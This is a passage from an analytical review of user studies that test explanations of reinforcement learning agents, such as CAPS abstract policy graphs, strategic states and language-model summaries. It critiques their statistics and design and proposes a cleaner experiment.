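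The descriptions may even make the agent seem more predictable than it is. The researchers could write that the agent in cluster 3 "prepares to jump to a higher ledge" because they had seen the jumps that followed. A viewer who reads this and then watches the agent jump will probably feel that the description explained the jump. But most people who saw a ninja walking towards a higher ledge would expect it to jump even without the description.

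The method may also work less well on weak policies. An agent that has not learned to play well may have no consistent skills for the clusters to match, and its features may not yet separate the situations that matter. Zhang and colleagues supply training commands that run for 25 million steps on the easy version of a game. If weak agents produce poor clusters, the method is less useful for finding faults, because the operator of a badly trained agent most needs an explanation but is least likely to get clear clusters.

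## A prediction test with lay users: the CAPS study

McCalmon and colleagues asked online workers to predict what an agent would do next, which the people who rated Zhang and colleagues' clips never had to do. Their study tested CAPS (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries), which groups an agent's states partly by learned value, describes each group in plain English and draws the groups as a graph. The workers made far better predictions with this graph than with two earlier kinds of graph, but only the CAPS graph had descriptions.

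### How CAPS groups the states

CAPS needs fewer than 500 steps of the agent's play. For each step it records the state, the action, the value V, the next state and how undecided the agent was between actions. It clusters the records with CLTree, an algorithm that scatters artificial points evenly among the real ones and trains a decision tree to tell the two apart. The tree separates regions crowded with real points from nearly empty ones, and the crowded regions become the clusters. Unlike k-means, CLTree is unlikely to split evenly spread values, because the real and artificial points would be distributed the same way.

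Clustering by state alone works if similar states have similar values or lead to the same action. This isn't always true, so McCalmon and colleagues added the value V and the action to the data being clustered. CAPS can therefore separate left-leaning poles from right-leaning ones in CartPole, which grouping by value alone would mix.

Cutting the tree nearer its root gives fewer and larger clusters. Users can choose where to cut, or let CAPS pick the height l with the lowest score:

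$$\text{score}(l)=\zeta(C_l)+\frac{1}{|C_l|}\sum_{c\in C_l}H(\Pi(c))+\alpha\,|C_l|$$

Here C_l is the set of clusters at height l, and |C_l| is their number. The first term, ζ, is the value error, which compares each cluster's average value with the value implied by the graph's arrows:

$$\zeta(C_l)=\frac{1}{|C_l|}\sum_{c\in C_l}\Big(V(c)-\gamma\sum_{c'}P(c,c')\,V(c')\Big)^2$$

V(c) is the average of V over the states in cluster c, and P(c,c′) is the share of recorded steps from c that lead to c′. The second term in the score is the average entropy, which measures how mixed the agent's actions are within a cluster. It is 0 if the agent always takes the same action there and about 0.69 if it splits evenly between two actions. The last term adds a penalty, α, for every node.

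The size of the explanation CAPS produces can depend on the units of reward. Suppose a graph with four nodes has a value error of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.7, and a graph with eight nodes has a value error of 0.2 and an entropy of 0.5. With α at 0.1, the scores are 1.6 and 1.5, so CAPS picks the larger graph. Halving every reward leaves the best policy the same, but the value errors shrink to a quarter because they are squared. The scores become about 1.23 and 1.35, so CAPS now picks the smaller graph.

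The published formula for the value error also leaves out the reward for the step. In a task with a reward of −1 per step, V is always 1 lower than the discounted value of the next state, so even a perfectly accurate graph with one node per state would have an error of 1. In the tasks that McCalmon and colleagues tried, however, both the value error and the entropy fell as the graphs grew.

### Labels made from predicates

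The researchers wrote ten predicates for Mountain Car, the hill-climbing game used in the study. Five describe the car's position (such as "At the bottom") and five describe its speed (such as "Moving right quickly"). Only one predicate of each kind can be true at a time.

CAPS keeps the predicates that are true in a large enough share of a cluster's states. It joins predicates with "and" if they are of different kinds and strongly correlated, and otherwise with "or". In their 2023 extension of the CAPS paper, Liu and colleagues give the example of a node labelled "High up on the left slope and Moving left slowly". The agent never accelerates there, its chance of failing is 0 per cent, and it has 47 steps left. A person can easily picture this situation and see what the agent will do.

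Other labels are less helpful. One CartPole label describes the cart as "either moving left or right", which rules out almost nothing. The correlation rule can also make a label vaguer than necessary. Suppose two predicates of different kinds are independent and each true in 90 of a cluster's 100 states. Both are true together in 81 states, but their correlation is zero, so CAPS joins them with "or".

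An earlier method by Hayes and Shah uses a predicate only if it is true in every state of a group, and it often found no description at all. McCalmon and colleagues accepted some vagueness to avoid this problem.

CAPS relies on the user to supply the predicates. Applying it to a new game involves writing them as a class in the program, according to the instructions that McCalmon and colleagues published with their code. Most lay users would need a programmer's help. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that words such as "slowly" are subjective.

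### Accurate clusters and accurate words

Outside Cliffworld, CAPS matched or beat both APG Gen's graphs and Zahavy and colleagues' graphs on fidelity. Its fidelity was similar for agents trained with PPO and with DQN.

These figures describe the clusters, not the labels. CAPS adds the labels after clustering, so a badly chosen predicate can't reduce fidelity. To calculate fidelity, a program uses exact numbers to place each state in a cluster, but a person has only the labels. If two nodes have similar labels but different actions, a person may choose the wrong one even when the graph's fidelity is high.

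The words can be tested separately. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, also describe a policy using clusters and predicates, but they apply the predicates first and cluster the results. They then convert the text into rules, use the rules to choose actions, and compare these with the agent's recorded actions. They also count the descriptions that appear under more than one action, since these would leave a reader unsure which action to expect.

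Their program can also write its own predicates. For each feature, it trains a small decision tree to predict the agent's action from that feature alone, then uses the tree's cut-offs as the boundaries between "low" and "high". Terra and colleagues report that these rules performed satisfactorily on some tasks. A test like this shows what a computer can recover from the text, but people may recover less.

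### What the workers had to do

McCalmon and colleagues recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They report 120 participants, but the responses in their results add up to 163, the figure that Liu and colleagues report for the same study. The workers were English speakers in North America who had completed at least 1,000 approved jobs. They didn't need to know anything about machine learning, and each correct answer earned them a bonus of half their basic pay.

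Each worker saw a still frame from Mountain Car. The researchers had picked three frames by hand, showing the car on the left slope, at the bottom and on the right slope. They split the workers into four groups. One group saw no graph, and each of the others saw a graph made by a different method: CAPS, Topin and Veloso's APG Gen, or Zahavy and colleagues' method.

Workers with a graph first chose the node that matched the frame. After learning which node was correct, they chose the action the agent would probably take next. Workers without a graph chose only the action. The table covers all the responses.

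| Graph | Responses | Average time | Right node | Right action | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 37 s | – | 3% | – |
| APG Gen | 39 | 130 s | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy | 45 | 115 s | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 114 s | 78% | 87% | 70% |

CAPS leads by a wide margin on both questions. McCalmon and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for every comparison, so its lead is very unlikely to be due to chance.

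The second question is easier than it looks, because workers with a graph already knew the right node and only had to read the action from it. With CAPS, 32 of the 36 workers who had found the node themselves chose the right action, and the percentages imply that 8 of the other 10 did too. With the Zahavy graph, 7 of the 19 who had found the node and 14 of the other 26 chose correctly, so many workers couldn't work out the action even when they knew the right node.

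The layout may have contributed to this gap. CAPS shows the actions and their probabilities on the arrows, whereas APG Gen attaches actions to the nodes. McCalmon and colleagues made this change to improve readability, but they didn't test its effect separately.

### Where the 80 per cent comes from

The CAPS abstract reports that users interpreted the agent accurately 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the next best method. These figures come from the 20 longest responses in each group. Across all responses, the figures are 70 and 16 per cent.

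Hurried workers may not have read the graph, which is a reason to exclude them, but the researchers had already set minimum times of 60 seconds for the first question and 30 for the second. Keeping only the 20 slowest responses for each graph discards 26 of the 46 for CAPS and 25 of the 45 for the Zahavy graph. It also increases CAPS's lead from about fourfold to eightfold. The time a worker takes may depend on the graph as well as on how careful the worker is, so the filter may select different kinds of people in each group.

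McCalmon and colleagues write that responses improved with time for every graph except APG Gen's, but their results don't support this. Among the 20 longest responses for the APG Gen graph, 40 per cent of actions were right, compared with 28 per cent among all responses. For the Zahavy graph, the share who got both answers right fell from 16 per cent among all responses to 10 per cent among the 20 longest. With only 20 people per group, neither difference means much. The result for all responses is strong enough without singling out the longest ones.

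### Why people did worse than guessing

Without a graph, only one of the 33 workers chose the right action. The car can accelerate left, accelerate right or do neither, so a random guess should be right about a third of the time. If all 33 had guessed at random, the chance of no more than one being right would be about 1 in 37,000. The workers evidently shared a wrong idea of what the agent would do, rather than guessing.

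In Mountain Car, the trained agent mixes all three actions at the bottom of the valley, and high on the left slope it stops accelerating and lets the car roll. Most people would probably expect it to accelerate right, because the goal is a flag on top of the right-hand hill. McCalmon and colleagues chose Mountain Car because its best strategy is counter-intuitive, so people would need an explanation.

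This is a sensible reason to choose the game, but it makes the baseline score, from the group without a graph, unusually low. That group scored 3 per cent, so common sense probably gave the wrong answer in all three frames. If "accelerate right" had been correct in one of them, the group would probably have scored about 33 per cent. In a frame where the obvious answer was right, people might have done just as well without a graph.

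CAPS's 87 per cent is still well above chance, while the Zahavy graph's 47 per cent is only a little above it and APG Gen's 28 per cent is no better than chance. These two graphs may have helped mainly by making people doubt their first idea. A sentence explaining that the car rocks back and forth to gain speed might have done the same, but no group received one.

### The labels may explain the whole result

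Only the CAPS graph had verbal labels. The first question asked workers to match a picture to a node, which is much easier when the node has a description. Only 3 per cent of workers found the right node in APG Gen's graph, whose nodes had neither words nor pictures, compared with 42 per cent in Zahavy's, whose nodes had pictures, and 78 per cent in CAPS's. We would expect the same order if only the descriptions affected the results and the clusters had no effect.

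The labels also supplied information that the frames lacked. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a still image doesn't show the car's speed. A car high on the left slope could be climbing or rolling back down, and the agent may act differently in the two cases. Once workers learned the correct CAPS node, they could read in its label which way the car was moving and roughly how fast. The other graphs didn't have this information in words.

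A fairer comparison would have been easy. CAPS adds its labels after clustering, so the same program could have labelled APG Gen's clusters too. Another group could have seen the CAPS graph without its labels. If the labelled APG Gen graph had done as well as the labelled CAPS graph, the labels would explain the advantage of CAPS. If the labelled CAPS graph had still done better, its clusters would explain part of the advantage.

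Another test could use a table that lists the agent's most common action for each of the 25 combinations of five positions and five speeds. The table wouldn't need a clustering algorithm, and lay users might find it just as useful.

The study also can't show whether learned values helped. CAPS clusters states by position, speed, action and value, and McCalmon and colleagues didn't show workers a graph made without the values. Position, speed and action alone may produce equally good groups in Mountain Car, where the state is only two numbers.

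### The best case for CAPS

McCalmon and colleagues wanted an explanation that lay users could follow, so they can fairly count the labels as part of their method. The study's results are clear enough to guide a choice between these three graphs as published. People with no required training spent about two minutes on a misleading game, and most of them predicted the agent correctly.

The researchers also argue that the study may underestimate CAPS, because in normal use people would write the predicates themselves and would already know how scenes match labels. The workers most like these users were those who found the right node, and 89 per cent of them then chose the right action. The argument is plausible if users have help with the programming. But telling the other workers the right node had much the same effect, so the 89 per cent figure mainly reflects how easily people can read the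 arrows.

In the one test of the clusters themselves, McCalmon and colleagues compared CAPS graphs of different sizes, all labelled by the same method. The size chosen by the scoring formula best balanced people's prediction accuracy against how unmixed the actions in each cluster were. This suggests that the formula picks a sensible number of nodes, at least for this game, but it doesn't show that clustering with V is better than clustering without it.

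### Students and "what if" questions

Liu and colleagues added two numbers to each node, the expected number of steps left and the chance of failure. They also built a tool that lets people ask what would happen if the agent took a different action. To test these additions, they invited 50 students from one university to study CAPS graphs for Mountain Car and a simple grid world.

The students predicted the number of steps the agent would need, its chance of failure at the start and its action in a given state. In Mountain Car, they were right 79.5 per cent of the time about steps and 97.7 per cent of the time about both failure and action. In the grid world, they were right 60.8 per cent of the time about steps, 94.1 per cent about failure and 96.1 per cent about action. The graph contains the answers to all three questions, so these results show that students can read it. The researchers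 suspect that the score for steps was lower in the grid world because students counted squares in the picture instead of using the graph.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that CAPS is better than another explanation or than none. Students asked their "what if" questions after answering the other three, so asking them can't have improved those answers.

The abstract says that 68.2 per cent of users became more confident that they understood the agent. The paper's tables give much lower figures.

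| Change in confidence | Mountain Car | Grid world |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 47.7% | 29.4% |
| Stayed the same | 34.1% | 51.0% |
| Fell | 18.2% | 19.6% |

Even these changes are hard to interpret, because students rated their understanding of the environment before the study and their understanding of the agent's behaviour afterwards. A student could easily give different ratings without having learned anything.

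Students who became more confident may have had good reason. In Mountain Car, 95 per cent of them had estimated the number of steps correctly, compared with 75 per cent of those who became less confident and 60 per cent of those whose confidence didn't change. However, only eight students became less confident.

### A larger study with a different task

The closest thing to a replication is *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2024), whose team included some of the CAPS researchers. It tested explanations of agents that steer towards a goal while avoiding obstacles. An attacker sometimes forces an agent to take bad actions, and some agents have a safety mechanism to protect against this. The researchers recruited 270 people, with 30 in each of nine conditions that combined three kinds of explanation with three safety mechanisms.

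Participants watched videos of an agent with and without its safety mechanism. They then said what the agent would probably do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. The study used three kinds of explanation. The first gave the estimated future reward and risk at selected moments, the second was a CAPS graph, and the third, xSRL, added these estimates to the graph's nodes.

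| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agents | Correct answers, protected agents |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates at selected moments | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| CAPS graph | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| CAPS graph with estimates (xSRL) | 60.4% | 77.4% |

CAPS graphs again did better than an alternative, with more people and a different task, but the lead was much smaller than in Mountain Car. All the graphs had labels, and every group received an explanation. The videos may also have revealed some of the answers, especially whether an agent would succeed.

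The comparison between CAPS and xSRL comes closer to testing whether learned values help people, because xSRL adds value estimates to a labeled graph. The estimates made no difference to accuracy for unprotected agents. For protected agents, accuracy was 3.7 percentage points higher with them, a difference of about 10 answers in 270 that could easily be chance.

Even that small difference is uncertain because Shefin and colleagues report inconsistent figures. Their results for CAPS with each of the three protected agents are 80, 40.2 and 73.3 per cent, which average 64.5 per cent, not the reported 73.7. If the lower average is right, adding the estimates raised accuracy by about 13 points, and the CAPS graph alone did worse than the estimates alone.

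## User studies that compare kinds of explanation

CAPS graphs helped people predict an agent's behavior far better than two other kinds of graph, but only the CAPS graphs had verbal labels. Other researchers have compared grouped explanations with animations, decision rules, values alone and different summaries of the same groups. In most of these comparisons too, the explanations differ in several ways at once, so a higher score is only weak evidence that the grouping helped. Participants' ratings of the explanations often disagree with the scores, so the two are best considered separately.

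### Summaries for a team of agents

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that grouping states doesn't always make a policy small enough to read. In one of their examples, three robots have to rescue a victim, clear an obstacle and put out a fire. With only six predicates, the policy had 63 abstract states and 577 transitions. Boggess and colleagues thought people would find this too complex, so instead of showing it directly, they used it to generate written answers to questions about the robots' behaviour and to calculate the team's most likely route through the task, which they showed as a chart with a row for each robot and a column for each stage.

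In one user study, people answered more questions correctly with the new explanations, shown as a chart, than with an animation of the robots. They also rated the new explanations higher. A chart is easier to consult than an animation, so this result doesn't show that grouping the states caused the improvement.

The same researchers followed up in November 2025 with *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, which deals with agents that each follow their own policy and see only what is nearby. Its summaries show which agents did each task and which tasks came first. For example, if robot 1 did task A, robot 2 did task B, and both then helped with task C, the summary puts A and B before C but leaves the order of A and B unspecified.

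The researchers recruited 20 people through university mailing lists. Each person used the new summary and a set of abstract policy graphs, one per robot, side by side. For each of the three most common plans, the new summary had a table showing which robots do which tasks and a written list of ordering rules. With each method, participants answered six questions, such as which robots were most likely to complete a task and whether one task always had to come before another.

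Participants averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with the new summary and 3.1 with the graphs, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The study had no group without an explanation, and someone who guesses gets about half of the yes-or-no questions right, so we can't tell how much the graphs helped, if at all.

Participants rated the new summary barely higher than the other method. They rated both on seven qualities, including understanding, satisfaction and trustworthiness, and the ratings differed significantly only on completeness. They gave these ratings after learning how many questions they had got right. The researchers suggest that people may have liked the graphs because they look like familiar flowcharts.

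This study can't show whether grouping helps, because both methods used the same abstract features. The new summary probably did better because it shows how the robots coordinate. Suppose that in 40 per cent of games robot 1 goes to the victim first and robot 2 to the fire, in another 40 per cent they do the reverse, and in the other 20 per cent both go to the victim. Each robot then goes to the victim first in 60 per cent of games. If each robot had a separate graph with its most likely route highlighted, a person could read both graphs correctly and still wrongly conclude that the robots usually go to the victim together, when they usually split up.

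A second study, with 21 people, compared old and new written answers to questions such as when certain robots do a task. People did better with the new answers on every type of question and rated them higher on all seven qualities. But the old answers listed only tasks that certainly come next, and the new ones also listed tasks that *may* come next. The result shows that this extra information is useful, but has little bearing on how to group states.

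### Grouping by route or by action

*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2023) came closer to comparing two groupings. Its method groups states that the policy is likely to move between, then picks out *strategic states*, which many of the agent's routes pass through on the way to another group.

The method first finds the most likely path between every pair of states. If the agent moves from state a to state b with probability 0.9, and from b to c with probability 0.5, the path from a to c has a probability of 0.45. Taking the negative logarithm of each probability turns this multiplication into addition, so a standard shortest-path algorithm can find the most likely path. The method uses these paths to give each state a list of coordinates, x, and looks for clusters that make this sum small:

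$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{s\in C_i}\Big[\lVert x_s-\mu_i\rVert^2-\eta\,N(s,C_i)\Big]$$

The first term is the same as in k-means. N(s,C_i) is the number of most likely paths that start elsewhere in cluster C_i, leave the cluster and pass through s. The weight on this count is η. Because the weighted count is subtracted, the algorithm tends to keep a doorway in the same cluster as the room whose exit paths pass through it.

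In a grid of four rooms, the clusters matched the rooms almost exactly, and the strategic states were the doors. Grouping the same squares by action spread each group across several rooms. The action groups are more accurate by the usual measure of fidelity, since the agent takes different actions in different parts of a room. But a person who knows which door the agent is heading for can work out most of its moves without memorising any squares. Measuring fidelity with one action per cluster would not capture this advantage.

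In larger games, Luss and colleagues included only states within a few moves of the current one. They chose the number of clusters partly based on what people could understand, so that number isn't independent evidence about the agent.

The user study used two agents trained on a small version of Pac-Man, one that tried to eat all the food and one that tried to hunt the ghost. Participants saw an explanation of one agent and answered "Eat", "Hunt" or "Unclear". The study used 32 responses from people with technical backgrounds, each covering ten explanations with strategic states and ten with rules from VIPER, the decision-tree method that groups states by action.

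Participants identified the agent's goal more accurately with strategic states than with VIPER (p = 0.01). They chose "Unclear" for fewer than 5 per cent of the strategic-state explanations, compared with more than 25 per cent of VIPER's. If "Unclear" counted as wrong, part of VIPER's lower score may reflect participants' caution. Guessing instead would have been right about half the time, adding at least 12 percentage points to VIPER's score and at most 3 to the score for strategic states.

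In this study, the ratings agreed with the scores. According to the longer version of the paper, *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), participants rated strategic states higher for completeness, sufficiency, satisfaction and ease of understanding.

The explanations differed in their pictures as well as their groupings. The strategic-state explanations showed a series of complete game boards, including which food the agent had eaten. The VIPER explanations gave five rules and three boards, which highlighted possible positions of Pac-Man, the ghost and the pill. The food eaten is an obvious clue to whether an agent's goal is to eat or hunt, so the boards alone could account for much of the result. The question also suited strategic states, which are meant to show where the agent is heading. Rules about actions might have done better if participants had been asked to predict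 the agent's next move.

### Concepts, values and grouping over time

In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) tested concepts that people had chosen in advance. For Connect 4, these included blocking an opponent's win and controlling the centre. A network learned to match each move with the right concepts, and a template turned these into explanations such as "Play column 4 because it provides center dominance".

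The participants, all novices, played three games, watched an expert agent play with or without explanations, and then played three more. The researchers scored how much the participants' play improved. Participants didn't predict what the agent would do. Each condition had 15 people, making 75 in Connect 4 and 105 in Lunar Lander. The table gives the average change in score per move.

| Explanation | Connect 4 | Lunar Lander |
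|---|---|---|
| None | −0.039 | −0.051 |
| Action only | −0.041 | −0.049 |
| Action and values | −0.104 | −0.067 |
| Concepts | 0.215 | −0.043 |
| Concepts, grouped over time | – | 0.100 |
| Most important concepts only | – | 0.034 |
| Most important concepts, grouped over time | – | 0.156 |

In Connect 4, people improved significantly more with concept explanations than with value explanations, the action alone or no explanation. The value explanations compared the chosen action's value with those of the alternatives, and people who saw them did no better than people who saw no explanation. This gives some support to Bekkemoen and Langseth's view that people lack an intuition for values. It isn't evidence against clusters made from values, because these participants saw the values themselves rather than clusters.

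The scoring favoured the concept explanations. In Connect 4, a player earned 1 point for playing in the centre, 1 for making three in a row, 5 for blocking a win and 10 for winning. The concept explanations taught people to make these moves, so a person could score higher after learning to play in the centre and still lose every game. Even better play wouldn't show that people understood the agent, because a good book on Connect 4 might have improved their play similarly.

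The Lunar Lander results are more informative about grouping. The agent acts many times a second, and plain concept explanations repeated nearly the same long sentence at each step. Grouping over time replaced consecutive explanations with one instruction, such as alternating the left and right engines for the next four steps to reduce tilt. This raised the average change in score by 0.143 when the explanation included every concept, and by 0.122 when it included only the most important ones.

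These comparisons isolate the effect of one kind of grouping better than any others in these studies, because the concepts came from the same source and only their grouping over time changed. However, Das and colleagues report significant improvements only for the version that also dropped less important concepts, and only over the plain concepts and the three conditions without concepts. Those improvements may have come from the shorter text being easier to remember. The method also groups consecutive steps, whereas a cluster can contain states from different games.

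The ratings were almost useless for telling the explanations apart. People in every condition tended to agree that their play had improved, including those who saw no explanation, whose scores fell slightly on average. Those who saw an explanation generally agreed that it had helped them understand the game, even when it consisted only of the action.

### A written summary against video clips

Ratings and scores also diverged in *From Actions to Words*, a larger study by Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026). Their method, SySLLM, first described in 2025, uses the language model GPT-4 Turbo to summarise an agent's behaviour. A program turns each step of 50 games into a caption, such as "the agent is facing a locked door and moves forward". GPT-4 Turbo reads the captions and writes several summaries, and the program picks one that is neither the most typical nor the most unusual.

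They compared these summaries with HIGHLIGHTS, a method that selects varied video clips of important moments. A moment is important if the agent's choice matters a lot, which HIGHLIGHTS measures by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

HIGHLIGHTS selects what to show people using the same gap that VIPER uses to select training examples, so it also avoids the main problem with grouping states by V.

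The 192 participants learned about three agents that look for a key and unlock a door. One agent played well, another could see only a few squares, and the third moved at random. For the ratings, each participant watched a two-minute video of one of the first two agents and then judged both kinds of summary. Participants rated the written summaries higher on all eight scales, and 75.5 per cent preferred them.

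For the scored task, each participant saw only one kind of summary. For each of the three agents, they read or watched the summary and picked the agent it described from three short videos. People did better than guessing with both kinds, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the kinds for any agent. For the agent with limited vision, those who read the text were more confident but not significantly more accurate. From the ratings alone, a researcher would have concluded that the text was much better.

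Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did. But the language model received only captions of the agent's behaviour, not the agent's network, so the reasons it gave were guesses. Graduate students who had watched the agents endorsed about 84 per cent of its points, counting a partial match as half. All the experts who judged one agent's summary rejected the point that the agent often checks for walls. Someone relying on that summary could not have known which point was wrong.

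Neither method shows people any clusters, but the text describes patterns that recur across many situations, such as following the wall on the right. People who watch the clips have to find these patterns themselves. The comparison is hard to treat as a test of grouping, because the methods also differ in that one uses text and the other uses video.

### How people fill in what they haven't seen

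No summary covers every state, so people have to work out what the agent will do in the states it leaves out. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) studied two ways of doing this. A person can find the most similar example and predict the same action, or can work out the agent's goal and plan a route to it. Lage and colleagues used a program to select the best examples for each approach.

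In their simulations, examples chosen for one approach were often of little use for the other. In one task, a grid in which the agent prefers some colours of tile to others, a program answered the same questions that people later answered. When it used the approach the examples were chosen for, it was right 78 or 100 per cent of the time, depending on the approach. When it used the other approach, it was right 11 or 22 per cent of the time.

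The researchers then gave the summaries to 147 people, who each predicted nine actions. About half saw the coloured grid, and the rest saw a simulation of HIV treatment in which the agent chooses drugs based on six blood measurements. The researchers disguised the disease and the drugs.

| Task | Examples chosen for copying | Examples chosen for inferring goals | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 45% | 33% | 25% |
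| Coloured grid | 38% | 37% | 20% |

In the HIV task, 78 per cent of participants described copying from similar cases, and one described inferring a goal. The examples chosen for copying helped participants get about one more answer right out of nine. In the grid task, 27 per cent described inferring a goal, 15 per cent described copying, and the rest gave descriptions too vague to classify. The choice of examples made no significant difference there.

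People who inferred a goal in the grid were right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for those who copied. Participants chose their own approach, so those who inferred a goal may simply have been more careful or better at the task. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that it cared only about colours.

These findings may explain why the results of other studies vary. Strategic states show where an agent is heading, so they should help people who are thinking about goals, and the questions in the Pac-Man study were about goals. A group of similar states with the same action should help people who copy the agent's actions. It should also suit an unfamiliar task such as the HIV simulation, where few people can guess the agent's goal. Grouping by value suits neither approach particularly well, because states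 with equal values can need different actions and lead to different places. These predictions come from a single study, which showed people examples rather than clusters.

The HIV simulation would be a good place to test it. In another part of their work, Lage and colleagues used k-means to divide its states into 100 clusters. They could predict the agent's action correctly more than 95 per cent of the time by choosing the most common action in each cluster. A computer can predict this agent well from clusters, but a person could hardly learn 100 of them.

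### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies only the way states are grouped. *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a pilot study that comes fairly close. Participants watch an animation and pick the matching record of play from six, which are either complete or abstracted. The study can show whether abstraction preserves what people need, but it doesn't compare one way of grouping with another.

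A better experiment would use one trained agent, one set of recorded states and several graphs that look alike. Mountain Car would be convenient because CAPS already has predicates for it. The agent has three actions, so every graph could have six nodes. The same program would write all the labels, and every graph would show the agent's actions the same way.

| Graph | How the states are grouped |
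|---|---|
| Value | by V, in six ranges |
| Action and value | by action, then each group split in two by V |
| Action and chance | by action, then each group split in two by a random boundary |
| Random regions | by the nearest of six randomly placed centres |
| Shuffled | each state assigned to one of six groups at random |

Comparing the second and third graphs would be most useful. Both separate states by action, so if people predicted the agent's actions better with the second, the improvement would come from the learned values. If people did as well with random regions as with any other graph, most of the benefit would probably come from the labels and layout.

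The shuffled graph would be too easy to beat because each of its groups would contain nearly every kind of state, making its labels as vague as "moving left or right". Random regions are a more demanding control because neighbouring states stay together and get sensible labels. The researchers should draw several sets of random regions and boundaries, since a single set might happen to suit the agent.

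Participants should see scenes picked at random from the agent's games, with an arrow showing the car's speed. They should try to find the right node themselves and predict the action before learning whether the node was correct. A second group should answer without a graph, and a third should read only a sentence explaining the car's strategy. Comparing the first and third groups would show whether a graph helps enough to justify the extra effort.

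The questions should cover more than the agent's next action. Value groups might be poor for predicting actions but good for judging how close the agent is to success, and a single combined score would hide this. Participants' ratings should be collected after these questions and reported separately.

The researchers should also calculate how well a program could answer from each graph. In the corridor example, a program could get at most 50 per cent of moves right on average when squares are paired by value, and 100 per cent when they are grouped by action. If people scored 50 per cent with the first graph and 70 per cent with the second, the second would be more useful, even though people matched the program only with the first. Without the program's scores, it would be hard to tell whether people did badly because the grouping was inaccurate or because they couldn't read it.

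If each person answered one question, such a study would need about 290 people per graph to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 70 and 80 per cent correct answers. The CAPS study had about 40 people per graph, enough to reliably detect a gap of about 27 percentage points. Asking each person ten questions would reduce the number of people needed, but by less than a factor of ten, because someone who misreads a graph once will probably misread it again.
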